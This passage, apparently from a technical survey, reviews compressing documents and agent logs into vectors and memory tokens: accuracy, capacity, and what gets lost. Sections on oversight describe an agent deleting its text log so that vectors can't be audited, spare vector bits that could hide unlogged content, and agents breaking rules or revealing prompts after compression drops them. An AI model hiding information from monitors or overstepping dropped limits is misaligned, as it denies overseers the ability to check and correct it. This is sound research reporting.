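Cheng and colleagues also looked at how the document changed individual answers. Of the questions that Mistral-7B could answer without the document, it still answered 74.1% correctly when given the document as text, and 82.3% when given it as a vector. Of the questions it had got wrong, it answered 29.5% correctly with the text and 22.2% with the vector. They interpret the first result as robustness to misleading documents. But both results would also follow if a vector influenced the answer less than text does, whether the document is right or wrong.

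### Training the compressor for the task

A search engine's embedding only has to distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones, so it won't necessarily preserve everything a reader model might need. Rau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Context Embeddings for Efficient Answer Generation in RAG*, instead train a compressor to preserve that information. Their system, COCOM, uses Mistral-7B with LoRA adapters as both compressor and reader. Training follows the same two stages as for the in-context autoencoder, but also updates the reader. Because the compressor never sees the question, the system can compress the whole collection in advance.

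The reader received five passages of about 128 tokens each. The table gives its average accuracy on five question sets, the time to generate answers, and the disk space needed for 24 million passages. Accuracy counts only exact matches with the correct answer.

| What the reader received | Accuracy | Time | Storage for vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 41.6% | 159 ms | – |
| Full text | 62.3% | 1,064 ms | – |
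| Vectors, compression ratio 4 | 58.5% | 371 ms | 6.06 TB |
| Vectors, compression ratio 16 | 57.7% | 213 ms | 1.51 TB |
| Vectors, compression ratio 128 | 54.0% | 187 ms | 0.19 TB |

At a ratio of 128, each passage becomes a single vector, as in xRAG. A ratio of 16 already gives most of the speed-up, so going from 16 to 128 mainly saves disk space. At a ratio of 128, keeping the reader fixed instead of training it lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 51.9% to 42.1%.

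*PISCO* (2025), from Naver Labs Europe, keeps nearly the same architecture but drops the pretraining. It trains the compressor and reader only on a teacher's answers, as Mu and colleagues did with gist tokens. For each question, the teacher reads five documents as text. When each 128-token document was compressed into eight vectors, a ratio of 16, Mistral-7B answered 68% of questions correctly, compared with 71% with the full text. It took 0.06 seconds instead of 0.26. The larger Solar-10.7B scored 74% with vectors and 73% with text.

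These losses look smaller than COCOM's partly because the comparison is easier. Rau and colleagues fine-tuned their full-text baseline on the same kind of questions, while *PISCO* compares its trained models with the original ones. *PISCO* also counts an answer as correct if it contains the right phrase anywhere. By that measure, in the same tests, COCOM scored 61% at a ratio of 16. At a ratio of 128, PISCO scored 64% and xRAG 40%, though xRAG could use only one document, while PISCO and COCOM had five.

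Rau and colleagues found that pretraining added about three percentage points on Natural Questions at the highest compression ratio, whereas *PISCO* reports little benefit from it. The difference may be because a teacher's full answers provide more to learn from than the short reference answers in a dataset.

*OSCAR* (Louis, Formal and colleagues, 2026), the successor to PISCO, compresses documents after the question arrives instead of in advance, so the vectors can hold mainly the information the question needs. The paper reports inference two to five times faster than with full text, with little or no loss of accuracy, for models with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters.

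### Expanding the parts that matter

A fixed compression ratio treats a page's navigation menu and its key sentence alike. Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *REFRAG*, instead let the system keep some chunks as text. A small encoder turns every chunk of k tokens into one vector, with k set to 8, 16 or 32, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning picks the chunks to restore. The policy earns more reward the better the reader predicts the text that follows. If it restores a fraction p of the chunks, each of those takes up k positions and each of the others takes up one, so the overall compression ratio is

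k / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 16, restoring one chunk in fifteen lowers the compression ratio from 16 to 8. At that ratio, the reader predicted later text better from 16-token chunks with some restored than from 8-token chunks that were all compressed.

The speed-up depends on input length. With 16,384 tokens of context and k = 16, Llama-2-7B began its answer 16.5 times sooner than with full text when the vectors were already stored, and 8.6 times sooner when the system had to compute them. With k = 32 and stored vectors, it began about 31 times sooner. In the question-answering tests, which used at most ten short passages, the speed-up was 5.3 times, and average accuracy was about the same as with text.

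Lin and colleagues also compared eight compressed passages with one plain-text passage, which take the model about the same time to process. The compressed passages raised the average score on 16 tasks by 1.2 points, with a gain of about 3.5 points on the eight multiple-choice tasks and a loss of about one point on the other eight. On Natural Questions, the score fell slightly, from 24.0 to 23.0. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 29.2 to 3.3. Random guesses in the right format would score higher than either, so the model given compressed passages probably often failed to answer in the format that the strict scoring required.

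*SeDeM* (Haghifam, Cong and Sun, 2026) stores different vectors from the ones it gives to the reader model. It runs each 128-token segment through the lower layers of a model and averages the hidden states in groups of four, which leaves 32 vectors to store. When a question arrives, a selector picks the most relevant segments. A small network then expands each of their vectors back into four hidden states, and the system inserts these partway up the reader's layers. This decompression restores 128 positions for each selected segment, but they hold approximate hidden states rather than readable text.

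Selecting the top few segments is an all-or-nothing choice, so an error in the answer doesn't directly show how the selector should have ranked the segments it rejected. Haghifam and colleagues therefore train the selector with labels that mark which segments contain the evidence. CLaRa (2025) instead trains retrieval and generation together, using a smooth approximation of the selection step so that errors in the answer can also improve retrieval.

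With Llama-3.2-3B as the reader, SeDeM reached an F1 score of 58.3 on HotpotQA, compared with 38.0 for the in-context autoencoder and 36.7 for a fine-tuned model that read everything as text. Much of SeDeM's advantage over the autoencoder comes from the selector, since the scores were 65.0 and 60.0 when both compressors received only the segments known to contain the evidence. Ordinary retrieval scored 66.3 when it passed on two segments as raw text, compared with SeDeM's 58.3 with the same number of segments. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, SeDeM scored 21.9 and the full-text model 32.5.

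Expansion seems to help. When Haghifam and colleagues fed the stored vectors directly to the reader, the HotpotQA score fell from 49.4 to 30.1 in a controlled version of the test. However, the version without expansion also could not use some of the training losses, so removing expansion may not account for the whole drop.

### What an overseer can still check

Ordinary retrieval leaves a record, so users can check an answer against the original references. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) lists this among the advantages of retrieval.

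Precomputed vectors preserve part of that record. The xRAG collection stores every embedding alongside its document, so an overseer can use a log of the search results to identify which passages the system retrieved. The overseer can also rerun the compressor on a passage to check whether the stored vector matches, or give the reader the full text and see whether its answer changes. Because the system computed the vector before the question arrived, the vector can't contain any reasoning about that question.

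The log shows which passage was retrieved, but not what information the model got from the vector. In one of Rau and colleagues' examples, the question is who played Sarah Headley in the television series *When the Boat Comes In*, and the first retrieved passage names the actress, Rosalind Bailey. COCOM answered correctly at a compression ratio of 4 but not at 128. Someone auditing the second answer would find the right passage in the log and might reasonably assume that the name had been available to the model. Benchmark accuracy doesn't show how much information was lost either. Between ratios of 16 and 128, COCOM's average accuracy fell by less than four percentage points, but the overlap between its reconstructed passages and the originals fell from 99% to 55%.

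Vectors computed after the question arrives are harder to audit because the compressor can partly answer the question. *Say More with Less* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a compressor that reads the question together with the passages. When a language model turned its vectors into short readable prompts, some repeated the input, while others contained a possible answer or a line of reasoning. An overseer therefore can't assume that such a vector is just a shorter version of the document. Whether a monitor can reliably recover the contents of vectors is a separate problem.

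All these checks require the source text. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example stores its 16 vectors for a later task and deletes the work log. An overseer then can't compare the vectors with the original text, rerun the compressor, or give the agent the full text to see whether it would act differently. The retrieval log would show only that the agent loaded item 212 from its own memory. Unlike most outside documents, the agent's notes may have no other copy.

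Deleting the original text after compressing it saves little disk space. At a compression ratio of 128, COCOM's figures work out to about 8 kilobytes per passage, while a passage of 100 English words takes up roughly 600 bytes as plain text. The vector uses fewer positions in the reader's context than the text does, but more than ten times the disk space. An agent that writes notes in text and then compresses them could therefore keep the originals with little extra storage. An agent that makes its memory tokens directly from hidden states, without writing a note first, may have no text to keep.

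## How much text can a vector hold?

Each number in a vector usually takes up 16 bits of memory, which limits how much text the vector could possibly encode. For a vector of d numbers with b bits each, and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the ceiling as

tokens ≤ d·b / log₂|V|

because it takes at most log₂|V| bits to pick one token out of |V|. The small open model Llama-3.2-1B uses vectors of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. One vector therefore has 32,768 bits, a token needs at most about 17, and the ceiling is about 1,931 tokens.

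By the same count, the coding agent's 6,000-token work log needs at most about 102,000 bits. Sixteen vectors of 4,096 numbers take up about 1.05 million bits. Compressing the log into these vectors therefore uses 375 times fewer positions in the reader's context but about ten times as many bits. The vectors have more than 900,000 spare bits, which could hold content that was never in the text.

A gist token has even more room. In LLaMA-7B, its keys and values across all layers come to about 4.2 million bits, though only about half of those could vary independently, since the model computes the key and the value at each layer from the same hidden state. Mu and colleagues used a single gist token to replace instructions averaging 26 tokens, which take fewer than 450 bits to encode.

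A vector's raw bit count overstates how much it can usefully hold, because the model reading it has to recover the information. Changing the last binary digit of one number will rarely change the model's output, so most of these last digits store nothing the model can recover. Usable capacity has to be measured by experiment.

### Searching for the best vector

Kuratov and colleagues measured this capacity without using a compressor at all. They put a single vector m in front of a text t₁ … t_N, kept the language model's weights fixed, and adjusted only the numbers in m to minimise

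L = −Σᵢ log p( tᵢ | m, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁ )

Each text got its own vector, found by a separate search of up to 5,000 steps. For the larger models and longer texts, this took 10 to 20 minutes on one accelerator. A length passed if the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly, given the correct tokens before each one. The table shows the longest lengths that passed, in tokens.

| Reader | Passages from novels | Random words | Information gain on novels |
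|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 bits |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 bits |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 bits |

Information gain is the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's total surprise at a text:

gain = H(text) − H(text | m), where H = −Σᵢ log₂ p(tᵢ)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain on random words was 4,541 bits, close to the 4,866 for novels, even though the strings of random words were only half as long. A vector therefore seems to supply a roughly fixed number of bits for a given model. The model can reproduce a text if the text's total surprisal without the vector is below that number. Predictable text has fewer bits of surprisal per token, so a vector can hold more of it. Fan fiction published after the models' release gave almost the same results as old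 novels, so having seen the particular book in training made little difference.

Larger models generally did better, but size was not the only factor. Pythia-2.8B reached 128 tokens, while the smaller Llama-3.2-1B reached 512. Kuratov and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the quality of the models' training.

Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector. By this test, the agent's log would fit into 16 vectors if it is about as predictable as a novel.

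The gain of 4,866 bits is about 7% of the 65,536 bits in one of Llama-3.1-8B's vectors. Even in the best case, where one vector replaces 1,568 tokens, the plain text takes up only about 80% as much space as the vector. An ordinary file compressor such as zlib would more than halve the size of the text.

### Adding one token at a time

A model that scores 99% on this test may still be unable to recite the text. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progressive Cramming* that the test replaces each wrong token with the correct one before the model predicts the next, whereas a model reciting a text has to continue from its own output. When they had Llama-3.1-8B continue from its own output, using vectors that had scored 99.1%, it got 0.4% of the tokens right. The errors were concentrated in the first two tokens, and after a wrong start the model produced a different text.

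Their alternative is to lengthen the text gradually. The search starts with only the first token and runs until the model predicts it correctly. It then adds the second token and continues from the vector it just found until the model predicts both correctly. This repeats until a new token takes more than 1,000 steps or the whole text takes more than 10,000. On 50 passages from novels, Llama-3.1-8B reached an average of 1,438 tokens with every prediction correct. Tokens the model assigned low probability tended to take more steps, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.59 in four models, which fits the idea that a vector can hold a fixed number of bits.

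*Progressive Cramming* also lists perfect recitation without correction in its main results, but an appendix gives only about 68% to 70% for two of the models. The search stops as soon as the right token is barely ahead of the runner-up. Free generation processes sequences of different lengths from those in the search, so the hardware adds numbers in a different order. The resulting rounding differences can be enough to put the wrong token ahead. Running the recitation with the same sequence length as the search recovered most of the lost tokens. The other remedy is to require a clear lead for every token. In one version, this gave perfect recitation with Llama-3.1-8B but reduced the capacity by about half, to 700 tokens.

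Tarasov and colleagues also found that restricting the search made it work better. Instead of adjusting all the numbers in the vector e directly, they wrote it as

e = Wz + b

where z has far fewer numbers than e, typically 256, and the search adjusts W, z and b together for each text. The average for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1,438 to 1,697 tokens, and for SmolLM2-1.7B from 335 to 957. The final vector is no larger than before, so the original search had evidently missed much better solutions. All these capacities are therefore lower bounds on what a vector can hold.

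Capacity also depends on how many layers the reader has. Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first few layers of several models, briefly retrained them on ordinary text to repair the damage, and ran the search again. Qwen3-8B stored 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four and 625 with eight, compared with 774 for the full 36-layer model. They conclude that deeper layers unpack the information and wider vectors store it, so capacity rises with both depth and model size. SmolLM2-1.7B is an exception in two ways. It stored 455 tokens with eight layers but 335 with all 24, and with four layers it stored more than the much larger Qwen3-8B did. The full SmolLM2 model may have stored less than the eight-layer version because it didn't get the repair training.

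Giving each layer its own vector raises the limit much further. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 4,096 tokens this way, about ten times as many as from one input vector, using 16 times as many numbers. The 3-billion and 8-billion models reproduced 8,192 tokens, and a test at twice that length ran out of memory. These results suggest that the additional layers of a gist token could hold a great deal of text. However, they come from a separate search for each text, and the model could see the correct preceding tokens.

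### Room for more than the text

Many different vectors make a model recite the same text. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated their search from different random starting points, the vectors for one text were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Tarasov and colleagues started from the same point and varied only the search's step size. The resulting vectors reproduced the passage equally well, but they were about one and a half times as far from each other as from the starting point and lay in largely unrelated directions.

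Many bit patterns decode to the same text, which partly explains why usable capacity is so far below raw capacity. If 2ᵏ distinguishable vectors all produce the same log, the choice among them can convey k bits that never appear in the log. One bit is enough to record which of two plans an agent prefers, so the vectors could contain extra information even if the whole log can be recovered from them.

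The vectors still have a lot of spare room if we count only usable bits. Sixteen vectors at 4,866 bits each would hold about 78,000 bits, assuming capacity grows in proportion to the number of vectors. A small model's average surprisal on the novels in Tarasov and colleagues' tests was about 4 bits per token, and at that rate the log needs 24,000 bits. This leaves about 54,000 bits, enough for another 13,000 tokens of similar text. The estimate is rough because a real log could be more or less predictable than a novel.

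None of these experiments found a vector with a hidden message. The researchers optimised each vector to reproduce a given text, and the loss did not reward storing anything else. To use the spare capacity, a compressor would have to store extra information in the vector, and a reader would have to respond to it.

### Meaning or recitation?

A vector could reproduce a text perfectly and still be useless as a memory. An agent needs to use the information in its log, for instance to notice that a planned edit would break the rule about the database schema. If the vector only lets the agent recite the log, the agent would have to write it out again before using it. That would undo the saving in context positions and make the log readable to a monitor again.

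Tarasov and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions, using vectors from which the model could reproduce the question's context. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest ending to a short passage, SmolLM2-1.7B chose correctly 53.3% of the time with the passage as text and 34.6% with only the vector. Guessing would give 25%. Adding the vector in front of the original passage also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, from 61.9% to 40.8%.

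The damage was greater when the model had to write its answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.2% normally and 48.1% when a vector encoded the worked examples that precede the question. When the vector also encoded the question, the model gave no valid answers. With a random vector it scored 62.7%, so the drop comes from what the search puts into the vector. The complete failure may be less informative than it seems, because the search had trained that vector to make the model repeat the prompt rather than answer the question.

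In some middle layers, the vector drew 20% to 60% of the attention from later positions. To test whether this caused the drop in HellaSwag accuracy, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector at selected layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored normal accuracy but destroyed the model's ability to recite the text. Blocking it in the late layers, where the vector drew the most attention, changed almost nothing. The concentration of attention is therefore a symptom of the problem rather than its cause. The vector takes effect in the early layers, where the same interactions that let the model recite the text also interfere with its normal processing.

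Two more results from the same paper suggest that recitation needs little understanding. SmolLM2-1.7B could still reproduce 148 tokens after Tarasov and colleagues replaced the weights of all its transformer layers with random numbers, which left it unable to make sense of language. Lowercasing the end of a passage barely changes its meaning, but it sent the search in a very different direction.

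There is some evidence that vectors can hold meaning too. It comes from a variant in which the model produces the whole text at once instead of token by token, which Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) describe in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*. The input is one vector, e, followed by many copies of another, m. From such inputs, Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of natural text and 512 tokens of random words. In *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026) optimised such pairs for a set of texts and for paraphrases of each one. On a two-dimensional plot, the m vectors of paraphrases formed visible clusters, while the e vectors did so only weakly.

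They then tried to add meaning to e. Forcing it to resemble a standard sentence embedding spoiled the reconstruction. Requiring only that texts with similar embeddings have similar e vectors kept the reconstruction accurate and made the similarities match more closely. The study is small and they judged the clusters by eye, but it suggests that a vector can capture meaning and still allow accurate recall if it is trained for both. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that training compressors on reconstruction alone produced memory tokens that were good for nothing else. The poor question-answering in *Progressive Cramming* is therefore a warning about vectors optimised only for recall, and doesn't show how well a compressor trained on useful tasks will do.

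### Why a single pass stores so much less

A practical compressor reads the text once and outputs its memory tokens, because it can't spend 20 minutes searching for each vector. Kuratov and colleagues put the usual limit for lossless compression by such methods at about ten text tokens per vector, compared with as many as 1,568 for their search. The in-context autoencoder used 128 slots to reproduce about 500 tokens with few errors, while Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce a similar length from one optimised vector.

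Unlike a single pass, the search checks which tokens the model still gets wrong and adjusts the vector to correct them. A compressor gets this feedback only during training, on other texts. *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, isolated this difference in a small four-layer model. The model had to store pairs of short codes in eight vectors, then give the second code of a pair when shown the first. When it wrote the vectors in a single pass, it recalled 8 pairs perfectly, but accuracy fell to 45.5% with 16 pairs. Rereading the pairs several times did not reliably help. With five steps of gradient descent on the same eight vectors, it recalled 96 pairs at 88.4% accuracy.

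A compressor also has to learn a rule that works for all texts, and optimised vectors don't seem to follow an obvious one. Tarasov and colleagues found that a single W and b could serve 50 texts, averaging 742 tokens each, as long as the search adjusted them for those texts. When they kept W and b fixed and searched only for z on 50 new texts, the average fell to 8.7 tokens. The region of vectors that work also gets smaller as the text gets longer. In a two-dimensional slice around the solution, the area where the model still predicted more than 90% of tokens correctly shrank roughly a hundredfold from the start of a search to its end.

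Researchers disagree about how discouraging this is. Kuratov and colleagues drew straight lines between different vectors for the same text and found reconstruction errors along every line they examined. Mezentsev and Oseledets looked for curved paths and report that the solutions in their two-vector method form connected regions. They take this as a sign that a compressor could learn to find those solutions. The two findings are compatible, since a curve can connect two solutions even when the straight line between them contains errors.

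GradMem is a compromise that starts from a point learned in advance and searches for a few steps for each text. This is still slow. For a text of 8,000 tokens, writing the memory and reading it once took 4.9 seconds with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.7 seconds for processing the text normally, and the method became faster only after about 43 readings of the same memory. An agent might well consult a long-lived memory that often. However, this comparison measured only speed, and the reconstruction tests on pretrained Llama models used passages of just 32 tokens, with one or two vectors and one or two steps.

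## What do learned compressors lose or change?

A one-pass compressor stores far less in a vector than the vector can hold, so some of the text goes missing or comes out altered. Suppose the coding agent's log contains the path to the project's settings file, "conf/legacy/app-7f3a.yaml". The agent may retain only "conf/legacy/app", or it may retain "config.yaml", a name that thousands of other projects use. If the log also records that the test server copies its data from the production database, the agent may retain the reverse, that production copies from the test server. A truncated path usually causes a visible error, but a more common file name or a reversed relation can go unnoticed because it reads as smoothly as the original.

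### Exact strings and surprising facts

Mu and colleagues' 2023 gist model already dropped exact words. In December 2024, *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* documented such failures much more broadly. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B to compress long texts into gist tokens at ratios from 4 to 32. In the best design, the gist tokens sat at regular intervals in the text and passed on their keys and values. At a ratio of 4, Llama scored 60.6 on questions about retrieved documents, compared with 61.8 with full attention. On synthetic recall, which requires repeating exact details hidden in a long text, it scored 40.6, compared with 93.9 with full attention.

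The researchers tested how much detail the gist tokens held by training separate decoders to recover the few words that each gist token stood for. A decoder with 8 billion parameters got 77.3% of the text tokens right at a compression ratio of 4, 39.9% at 8 and 10.0% at 32.

Besides the weakness at the start of chunks ("lost by the boundary"), the study describes two other failure patterns. "Lost if surprise" concerns facts that don't fit the topic. The researchers took documents about a particular subject and inserted a sentence about the special food of either that subject or an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At a compression ratio of 4, the model recalled the food about 90% of the time in both cases. At a ratio of 8, it recalled 50.7% of the facts about the document's subject and 35.8% of those about Mr. Tree. An instruction about the database schema would be a similar stray fact in a log that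 is mostly about a failing test.

In the failure called "lost along the way", the model starts copying a string correctly and then makes mistakes. With compressed context, the model's accuracy on full 32-digit identifiers was less than half its accuracy on the first four digits. With full attention, accuracy hardly depended on length. The researchers suggest that compression scatters a long string across several gist tokens, so the model can find the beginning without finding the rest.

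The first of two attempted repairs added a loss that made a weak, one-layer decoder rebuild each snippet from its gist token, which forces the gist token itself to hold the detail. The second gave more weight in training to words that the model can predict well only with help from earlier chunks. Together they raised synthetic recall from 40.6 to 62.1 at a compression ratio of 4, but only from 13.8 to 14.9 at a ratio of 16. The first repair also helped at the boundaries, where accuracy on a set of reasoning problems rose from 41.3% to 47.8%.

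*UniGist* later found that most words in natural texts such as textbooks attend very little to earlier chunks, so training chunk by chunk teaches a compressor little about what information later chunks will need. Li and colleagues accepted that a 16-fold compressor will lose details and gave the model a tool that restores a chosen segment to its original text. This substantially improved the model's ability to find facts hidden in long inputs. The tool works only if the original text still exists and the model can tell which segment to restore, and an agent has no reason to look for a rule if compression has removed all trace of it.

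### Plausible replacements

*When Less is More: The LLM Scaling Paradox in Context Compression* (2026) reports that beyond a certain size, larger compressors make more mistakes, even though larger models are better at predicting text. The researchers trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 90 billion, each at compression ratios of 4, 16 and 64. All 27 compressors learned to help one fixed reader, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, reproduce a text and predict what came next.

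One text described the blue-banded bee, which shakes pollen loose from flowers. The reader's version contained only minor slips with a small compressor, but with a large one, the blue-banded bee became a honey bee and the flower shook its pollen onto the bees. The paper calls the first change "knowledge overwriting", because a common fact replaces the unusual one in the source, and the second "semantic drift", because the words remain but the relation between them changes.

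Either error barely lowers standard reconstruction scores such as BLEU, since a long passage may have only one wrong adjective or two swapped names. The researchers therefore tested the compressors with questions. To measure overwriting, they used passages that contradict common knowledge, such as one saying that Einstein was born in France, and counted an answer as correct if it followed the passage. To measure drift, they asked about details such as who did what to whom, or which person an exception applied to. The table shows some of the results at a compression ratio of 16, and a perfect score is 1.

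| Compressor | BLEU | Unusual facts kept | Relations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The largest Llama compressor had the best BLEU score in its family but the worst scores on both sets of questions. The high BLEU scores of the in-context autoencoder and DODO therefore don't rule out such errors.

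The proposed explanation rests on two measurements. For the first, the researchers stacked the memory tokens of many texts into a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which show how strongly the vectors spread out along each of a set of independent directions. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions in use:

effective rank = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

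Effective rank measures how many directions the vectors spread along, and it is 100 if they spread equally along 100 directions. Larger compressors had a higher effective rank. During training the rank rose and then fell, and after the peak a higher rank was associated with more overwriting. The researchers think the additional directions represent related meanings, which leaves the honey bee close enough to compete with the blue-banded bee. When they removed some of the weakest directions, the reconstructions became more faithful, but removing too many destroyed content.

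The second measurement is conditional entropy, the reader's average uncertainty about the next token when it has the memory tokens Z and the correct text so far:

H = −(1/L) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, Z) log p(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, Z)

Here L is the length of the text, and v ranges over the vocabulary. The reader was more uncertain with large compressors than with mid-sized ones, and higher uncertainty was associated with more drift. If the memory tokens don't specify which of two people made the call, the reader can output whichever version sounds more natural.

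The entropy result is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that larger compressors reached a lower training loss, because a well-calibrated reader's average uncertainty should be about the same as its average reconstruction loss. The researchers also used one training recipe for all sizes, and it may have suited the largest models less well. Still, the pattern held with other readers and after training on scientific abstracts, and it affected ordinary tasks. On MuSiQue, the F1 score was 33.3 with the original passages and 9.1 with no passages. When the reader first reconstructed the passages from memory tokens at a ratio of 4, the score was 24.1 with the smallest Qwen compressor and 14.6 with the largest.

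### Structural causes

Ye and colleagues attribute the problem to using a language model as a compressor at all. Their alternative, ComprExIT, blends layers and uses a transport plan to coordinate the slots. They removed each part in turn from the version built on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Using only the last layer lowered the average F1 from 66.6 to 49.4, while using only layer 9 lowered it to 63.9. Replacing the transport plan with ordinary attention over a local window lowered it to 61.9. Choosing a good single layer therefore avoids most of the loss from a poor one without blending, and coordination between slots adds a further gain.

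A compressor could score well because its vectors suit one reader model, even if they hold no more information than another compressor's. Ye and colleagues tested this by training a new 158-million-parameter decoder from scratch to reconstruct texts from each method's vectors. The decoder's loss per token was 4.29 with the in-context autoencoder's vectors, equivalent to choosing among 73 equally likely tokens, and 0.64 with ComprExIT's, equivalent to choosing between about two. The text is evidently much easier to extract from ComprExIT's vectors, but the autoencoder's may still contain the information, since a small new decoder may fail to extract what a large trained reader could use.

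The advantage holds for larger models but shrinks with stronger compression. At a ratio of 4, ComprExIT scored 72.9 with Llama-3.2-3B and 76.5 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 65.9 and 70.4 for the autoencoder. With the 1-billion-parameter model, its lead fell from 10.4 points at a ratio of 4 to 3.7 at a ratio of 16.

Exact wording remains a weak point, even though average F1 is nearly the same as with the full text. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from the passage, the 1-billion-parameter version reproduced the exact phrase for 51.4% of questions, compared with 71.9% for the tuned model with the full text. The average doesn't show this loss because the 1-billion-parameter version did better than the full-text model on some other question sets.

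### What happens to rules when agents summarise in text

Losing an instruction can do more harm than losing a fact, because the agent may keep working competently without the instruction. Most of the evidence for this comes from agents that summarise their history in ordinary language.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request that would break the rule. With the full history in context, no model broke it. After one round of summarising, they broke it in 30% of trials. Among 81 trials that three judge models checked, the models never broke the rule when the summary had kept it, but did so 40% of the time when the summary had dropped it.

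Two further experiments suggest that the missing rule caused the violations, rather than the length of the history. In the first, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary left it out, and in none after Chen put it back. In the second, Chen varied which model wrote the summary and which acted on it. The violation rate was 7% to 13% when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, regardless of which model acted, and 33% to 93% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it.

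Summarising raised violations of arbitrary company policies, such as a $100 limit on purchases, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations by only 6 points when the rule prohibited actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. Summarising is therefore riskiest for instructions that exist only in the agent's context. These summaries were deliberately short. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

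Frontier agents on long tasks lose rules too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to rebuild a program without copying the original, without using the internet and without wrapping the existing code. On average, the first summary dropped about one of these three rules, and about two were gone by the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to change about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. Yet the two models with million-token windows scored about the same however often their histories were compacted. An agent can reread its code to recover lost facts, but a rule from the user may exist nowhere else, so a benchmark that measures only task success won't detect the loss.

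The survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a much higher rate of loss. In one test, compactors kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Salle and colleagues note that this test used mostly open-weight models and cut their histories off artificially. The survey also reports that in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the system kept a claim but dropped the limits its source placed on its use.

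In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents stayed within their limits when they had the full context or a compacted one that kept the limits. They overstepped substantially more often only when compaction left the limits out. This is a better account than the survey's suggestion that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes the loss of rules. The survey's evidence is that agents solved as many software problems when placeholders replaced old tool outputs as when a model summarised the history. But both methods kept the original task prompt in context, as Salle and colleagues point out, so neither could lose the task's rules. Chen's tests also count against the suggestion, since deleting the oldest text led to more violations (38%) than summarising it (26%).

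Shortening an agent's standing instructions can also make it fail most of its tasks. In *Control Under Compression*, Hou and Yang (2026) compressed the documents that tell an agent which tools it has, how to call them and which policies to follow. Agents completed 93.8% of tasks with the full instructions and 92.7% when a model rewrote them at 75% of their length. At 35%, success fell to 19.9% with rewriting and 47.0% with a method that kept whole sections word for word. Nearly all the failures were wrong tool use or output that the software couldn't parse. Agents completed only 10.0% of tasks when a token-pruning method cut the text by half and lost some of the required tool and argument names. Hou and Yang didn't compress the agent's history, so their results are about operating instructions rather than memories.

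### Do memory tokens lose rules in the same way?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether a standing rule survives in an agent's memory tokens. The claim that it may not survive is an inference from text summaries and from two related experiments on vectors.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that delete entries from the key-value cache, not learned memory tokens. Models received a system prompt containing a rule not to reveal it, followed by a task instruction. As more of the cache was removed, the models still followed the task instruction well but began to reveal the prompt. Most of the methods had kept more entries for the task than for the rule. When the rule came second, the models followed the task less well, so the order of the instructions influenced what was preserved. This shows that cache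 compression can make a model stop following one instruction while it still follows another.

The other experiment does use learned memory tokens. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, compressed entire user requests and measured how often safety-trained models refused the harmful ones. One Mistral model's refusal rate fell from 62.8% to 10.9% with the in-context autoencoder, and a Llama model's fell from 96.2% to 36.5% with another compressor. The models still acted on the content of the requests, but in two of them the compressed requests no longer activated the internal pattern that normally accompanies a refusal. Adding a learned correction to the memory slots restored many of the refusals, so the models had not lost the ability to refuse.

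The refusals in that experiment came from the reader's training rather than from a rule in its memory, and ordinary systems, unlike that experiment, leave the user's latest request as text. But the experiment shows that a vector can carry the meaning of a text without having the same effect on behaviour. An agent could therefore fail to follow a rule even when the rule can be recovered from a memory token.

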